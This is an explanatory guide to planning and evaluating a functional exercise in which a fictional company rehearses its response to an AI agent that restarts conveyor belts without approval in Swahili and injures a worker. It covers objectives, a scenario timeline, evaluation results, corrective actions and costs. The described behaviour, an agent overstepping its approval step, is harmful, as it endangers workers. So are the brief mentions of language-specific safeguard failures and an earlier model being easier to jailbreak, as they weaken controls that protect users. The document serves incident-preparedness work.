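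A safeguard that fails in one language doesn't meet this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't even cover the OpenAI hack of 2026. The planners therefore add an injury to the scenario. Partway through the exercise, a customer writes that the agent restarted a belt without approval and broke a worker's finger.

Larkfield's lawyers then have to decide whether this was a "loss of control", which neither law defines. Company policy is to report doubtful cases. That policy is a judgment call, but a mistaken report does limited harm because both states accept amendments and exempt reports from public records requests.

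### The aim and objectives

The planners write one primary aim:

> Measure how quickly Larkfield's staff can restrict an unsafe agent and notify customers and regulators.

Chambers and colleagues recommend that an exercise have a single aim, although little evidence supports their advice. The aim here is to measure, not to train, so controllers won't explain anything to the players.

The aim has two objectives:

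1. Within two hours of an outside report, staff reproduce the fault, rate it and stop the agent from operating machines in the affected language.
2. Within four hours of learning about a possible injury, staff warn every affected customer and file any reports that state law requires.

Larkfield chooses a functional exercise because players in a tabletop exercise would only estimate how long these tasks take. The Manchester survey also gives this choice some support.

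### The capability targets

The planners take most of the tasks from published guidance on AI incidents. Their main source is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. They also use *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists actions that AI providers may need to take, such as restricting what an agent can do or returning to an earlier model. Some of those researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and would benefit if companies followed their advice.

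| Objective | Critical task | Size | Time limit | Source of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open an incident and save the logs, settings and model version | One report | 30 minutes after the researcher's report | Coalition for Secure AI |
| 1 | Reproduce the fault | At least ten attempts in Swahili and ten in English | 1 hour after the report | Brennen |
| 1 | Rate the fault | One rating, with reasons | 1 hour 15 minutes after the report | Coalition for Secure AI |
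| 1 | Restrict the agent and check the result from a customer's account | All 40 customers that use it in Swahili | 2 hours after the report | Gekker and colleagues |
| 2 | Tell a lawyer, who records when the company learned of the injury | One customer's email | 15 minutes after the email | New York's reporting rule |
| 2 | Warn customers | All 40 | 2 hours after the email | Coalition for Secure AI |
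| 2 | File reports | California and New York | 4 hours after the email | Both laws |

The guidance doesn't set time limits, so these are based on judgment. Four hours is far stricter than New York's 72 hours, but it fits in one working day and leaves time to make corrections or deal with a lawyer's absence.

Staff save the evidence before making repairs, which can destroy it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping an AI model's raw outputs because they can vary.

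Ten attempts are enough to detect this fault because the planners set it to appear in 30% of requests in Swahili. An engineer would miss it 70% of the time with one attempt, but only about 3% of the time with ten (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). A rarer fault would need more attempts.

Larkfield also has to write its own rating scale. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Larkfield rates a fault "critical" if it could physically hurt someone and appears without any special skill from the user, a threshold that also rests on judgment.

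### The role list

Sixteen people take part, and only half of them are players.

| Role | People | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Players: an incident lead, three engineers, two lawyers and two customer managers | 8 | The people who normally do these jobs take part, because stand-ins may make different decisions |
| Lead controller, who also headed the planning team | 1 | HSEEP allows this combination |
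| Simulation cell, playing the researcher, customers and regulators | 2 | One of them also keeps the timeline, as HSEEP allows |
| Ground truth advisor | 1 | Judgment: the fault appears at random, so someone must know the true rate |
| Safety controller | 1 | In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, no live monitor stopped the tests |
| Evaluators, including a leader from outside Larkfield | 3 | Savoia and colleagues' practitioners wanted outside evaluators; the number rests on judgment |

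The players work on a test copy of the agent with 40 invented customer accounts and simulated conveyor belts. The planners create the fault with a software switch that makes the copy skip the approval step at random, so they don't need a real attack. The fault appears whether or not the model recognizes the test.

Before play begins, the safety controller confirms that the copy can't reach the internet or any real machine, and that the lawyers will use imitation reporting forms. In California, developers file real reports through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and a fictional injury reported there by mistake could cause a real investigation.

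### The master scenario events list

The exercise starts at 9:00 on Tuesday, March 9, 2027. The controllers work from this timeline, which the players don't see:

| Event | Time | Type | What happens | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | Inject | The researcher emails records of ten requests in Swahili. In three, the agent restarted a belt without approval | An engineer opens an incident and saves the evidence by 9:30 |
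| 2 | 9:30 | Contingency inject | If no incident is open, the researcher phones the incident lead | The lead opens one |
| 3 | 10:00 | Expected action | Engineers finish reproducing the fault | The lead rates it by 10:15 |
| 4 | 10:20 | Inject | A customer with a large Swahili-speaking workforce asks Larkfield to leave the agent alone until Friday | The lead decides, and engineers restrict the agent by 11:00 |
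| 5 | 10:30 | Inject | Another customer emails that the agent restarted a belt on Saturday and broke a worker's finger | A lawyer records the time by 10:45 |
| 6 | 12:30 | Expected action | Customer managers finish warning customers | All 40 customers have the warning |
| 7 | 14:30 | Expected action | Lawyers finish the reports | Both imitation forms are complete, with reasons for each decision |

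Event 4 gives the incident lead a decision without an obvious answer, as Zacharis and colleagues recommend. The planners considered adding a call from a journalist but left it out because neither objective needs one.

The exercise introduces the injury after the engineers have had time to reproduce the fault. This order is a judgment call, meant to let evaluators see whether the lawyers hear about the injury while everyone else is busy with the restriction.

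### The completed evaluation guide

The evaluators turn their notes into this guide after the exercise:

| Critical task | Target | Result | Observation notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an incident and save evidence | 9:30 | Met at 9:22 | Engineer copied the logs before changing any settings. The contingency inject wasn't needed |
| Reproduce the fault | 10:00 | Met at 9:51 | Agent skipped approval in 4 of 12 attempts in Swahili and 0 of 12 in English |
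| Rate the fault | 10:15 | Met at 10:09 | Lead rated it critical |
| Restrict the agent | 11:00 | Met at 10:52 | Agent could still schedule work in Swahili but not operate machines. Engineer confirmed this from a customer's account. Lead refused the request to wait until Friday |
| Tell a lawyer and record the time | 10:45 | Missed | Customer manager forwarded the injury email to the lead at 10:41. Lead asked engineers to confirm the cause and called a lawyer at 12:05. Nobody recorded 10:30 as the time the company learned of the injury |
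| Warn customers | 12:30 | Late, at 13:15 | Draft was ready at 11:40 but needed a lawyer's approval |
| File reports | 14:30 | Met at 14:18 | Lawyers completed both forms. They decided that the 24-hour rule didn't apply because engineers had already restricted the agent |

The evaluators rate the first objective P (no difficulty) and the second M (major difficulty). They leave it to Larkfield's outside counsel to judge whether the lawyers were right about the 24-hour rule.

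Larkfield completed its reports almost three days before New York's deadline, but the rating is an M because the lawyers calculated that deadline from 12:05, when they first heard about the injury. The company had received the customer's email 95 minutes earlier, after its engineers had already reproduced the fault, so it arguably had reason to believe by 10:30 that an incident had occurred. A regulator might accept a later time, but Larkfield would be safer using the earliest plausible one.

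### The finding and its root cause

At the hotwash, the incident lead says the delay happened because everyone was busy. The evaluators' timeline doesn't support this, since the lead had time to refuse the other customer's request and check twice on the engineers' progress.

The lead didn't call a lawyer because, under Larkfield's incident plan, staff do so only after engineers confirm what caused an injury. Larkfield wrote this step in late 2025 with California's 15-day limit in mind, when waiting a day or two seemed harmless. New York later adopted a shorter limit that can begin before anyone is certain, but nobody at Larkfield was responsible for checking the plan against new laws.

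The finding in the after-action report reads:

> Larkfield's lawyers heard about a possible injury 95 minutes after the company did, and nobody recorded when the company first heard. Under the incident plan, staff call a lawyer only after engineers confirm the cause. No one is responsible for updating the plan when the law changes. In a real incident, New York's 72-hour deadline could pass before the lawyers knew about the injury.

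The warning to customers was late for the same reason. Larkfield's plan follows the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of responsibilities, in which communications staff write external messages and the legal team is accountable for them. The customer managers had a draft ready, but the lawyers couldn't approve it until they knew what had happened.

A long wait is realistic because AI failures can be hard to explain. Brennen warns that understanding one can take weeks. In its guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft adds that a failure may have several interacting causes, such as the training data and the user's situation, and that investigators may never isolate a single defect. It advises companies not to delay their response until they are certain, but Larkfield's plan required that delay.

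### The corrective actions

The company holds its after-action meeting on March 18, within the one to two weeks that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends for reviewing a real incident. The participants agree on three corrective actions.

| Corrective action | Owner | Due | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the plan so that anyone who receives a report of injury calls the lawyer on duty within 15 minutes, even if the cause is unknown | Head of incident response | March 26, 2027 | The new plan, and a test call to every lawyer on the duty list |
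| Add a field to the incident form for when anyone at the company first learned of possible harm, and have the form calculate each state's deadline from it | Head of compliance | April 9, 2027 | Correct deadlines for five invented cases |
| Assign one lawyer to check the plan against new laws every three months and before each model release | General counsel | April 30, 2027 | The lawyer's name and a signed record of the first check |

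HSEEP supports giving each action an owner and a date, and what happened to Exercise Alice's unassigned actions shows why both matter. The specific dates are based on judgment. The third action takes longest because it includes a full check of the plan, but it is the only one that addresses the root cause. If Larkfield stopped after the first two, it would meet New York's current deadline but could miss the next state's deadline.

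The participants also consider letting customer managers send warnings without a lawyer's approval, but decide against it because calling the lawyers earlier may solve the problem. The head of compliance will reconsider the idea if the next warning is late. The improvement plan records the decision and the reason.

### The retest

Larkfield tests the new procedure with three short drills between May 10 and June 11, each on an evening when a different incident lead is on duty. In each drill, a controller sends an invented report of an injury to a different part of the company, such as customer support, sales or the press office. The staff who receive it don't know the date in advance. Larkfield passes if a lawyer records the correct time within 15 minutes in all three drills.

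The evenings matter because the first exercise took place on a Tuesday morning, when all the players were at work. Changing where the report arrives helps test whether the rule works outside the group that took part in March.

As calculated earlier, three successes would still be weak evidence, so Larkfield also tracks real complaints of harm and measures how long each takes to reach a lawyer. It schedules a fourth drill for November to see whether the improvement has lasted, which the Manchester study couldn't show.

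The retest covers only the company's procedures. The planners created the fault themselves, so Larkfield doesn't need to repair the agent, and a good result wouldn't show that the real safeguard works in Swahili. A separate red team should test the safeguard in every language the agent supports.

### What it costs

These estimates rest on judgment, because none of the exercises discussed earlier offers a close comparison.

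| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the exercise and write the documents | 4 people × 20 hours | 80 |
| Build and check the test copy | 2 people × 15 hours | 30 |
| Train controllers and evaluators | 8 people × 2 hours | 16 |
| Run the exercise, with a briefing and hotwash | 16 people × 7 hours | 112 |
| Debrief and write the report | 8 people × 1 hour, plus 32 hours of writing | 40 |
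| Hold the after-action meeting | 10 people × 1.5 hours | 15 |
| Carry out the corrective actions | 3 actions × 10 hours | 30 |
| Run four drills | 4 drills × 5 people × 1 hour | 20 |
| **Total** | | **343** |

The total is nearly nine weeks of work for one person. About 31% of the hours come after the day of the exercise. Managers should reserve that time in advance, because a budget that ended with the hotwash would leave no time to fix the problem the exercise found.

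Larkfield could have saved time by dropping the second objective, since the lawyers, customer managers and some evaluators would not have needed to take part, but it would have missed its only important finding.

### A version for a small team

Suppose a company of 12 people sells a scheduling product built on another developer's model. The reporting duties in California and New York apply to developers that train very large models, so neither state's law requires this company to report. It still needs to restrict its product, warn customers and tell the model's developer.

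Six people can practice this in two hours. Four of them are players, one is both facilitator and controller, and one is an evaluator borrowed from another small company. The session has two parts:

1. **A 60-minute tabletop exercise.** The players discuss the researcher's report and then the injury. Brennen describes role-play sessions of this length about failures in fictional AI systems.
2. **A 30-minute drill.** An engineer restricts a test copy of the product while the evaluator times it, and another player checks the result from a customer's account.

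The remaining half hour is for the hotwash. The total is 27 hours: eight for planning, 12 for the session, four for a one-page report and three for a retest.

The drill is the most important part to keep, because a discussion might not reveal that only the founder has the password. The team should also make a one-page card with the names and phone numbers of everyone who can approve a shutdown. The trial of memory aids for paramedics supports this idea.

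The small version can't measure how long it takes to warn every customer, because nobody sends the warnings. It also depends heavily on one evaluator, so the team should record clock times and leave out ratings.

Some small companies train models large enough for the reporting duties to apply. New York fines only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to report, but smaller developers still have to file reports. Their exercises should keep the task of recording when they learned of an injury, which takes only a few minutes to practice.

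### When a new model arrives every few months

Larkfield couldn't repeat the full exercise for every model. With four releases, it would need about 1,370 hours a year, and each exercise would begin before the company had finished retesting the fixes from the previous one. A better plan is one full exercise a year and a one-hour drill before each release. This schedule is a judgment call, and it is lighter than the quarterly tabletop exercises that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends.

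Much of the original exercise can stay the same:

| Part of the exercise | What to do for a new model |
|---|---|
| Aim, objectives and time limits | Keep them, so that results remain comparable |
| Roles and evaluation guide | Keep them, but check who now holds each job |
| Test copy | Rebuild it with the new model and its current controls |
| Fault | Choose a different language and failure rate |
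| Injects | Rewrite any that depend on what the old agent could do |
| Legal deadlines | Check every state's law again |

Gekker and colleagues point out that a weakness discovered today may become irrelevant within months as models and their uses change. A company that rehearsed only the Swahili fault could therefore end up prepared for a problem its product no longer has. Practice in reproducing a fault, restricting an agent and calling a lawyer is likely to remain useful for longer.

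Both states require developers to publish a report that lists the supported languages when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Larkfield can use this requirement as a reminder to run the drill and choose the drill's language from the list. It could also make a successful drill a condition of release. Brennen similarly recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

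The drill should also test whether the plan's fallback still works. Returning to an earlier model is a common way to contain a problem, but customers may depend on something only the new model can do. The earlier model may also be easier to misuse, as Claude Fable 5's predecessor was in Anthropic's tests. Switching back to fix an approval step could therefore make the product much easier to jailbreak, so the incident lead should know both models' test results before choosing.

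The legal deadlines may change even if the model doesn't. In November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Larkfield's new legal reviewer would have to check whether those steps affect any time limit in the exercise.
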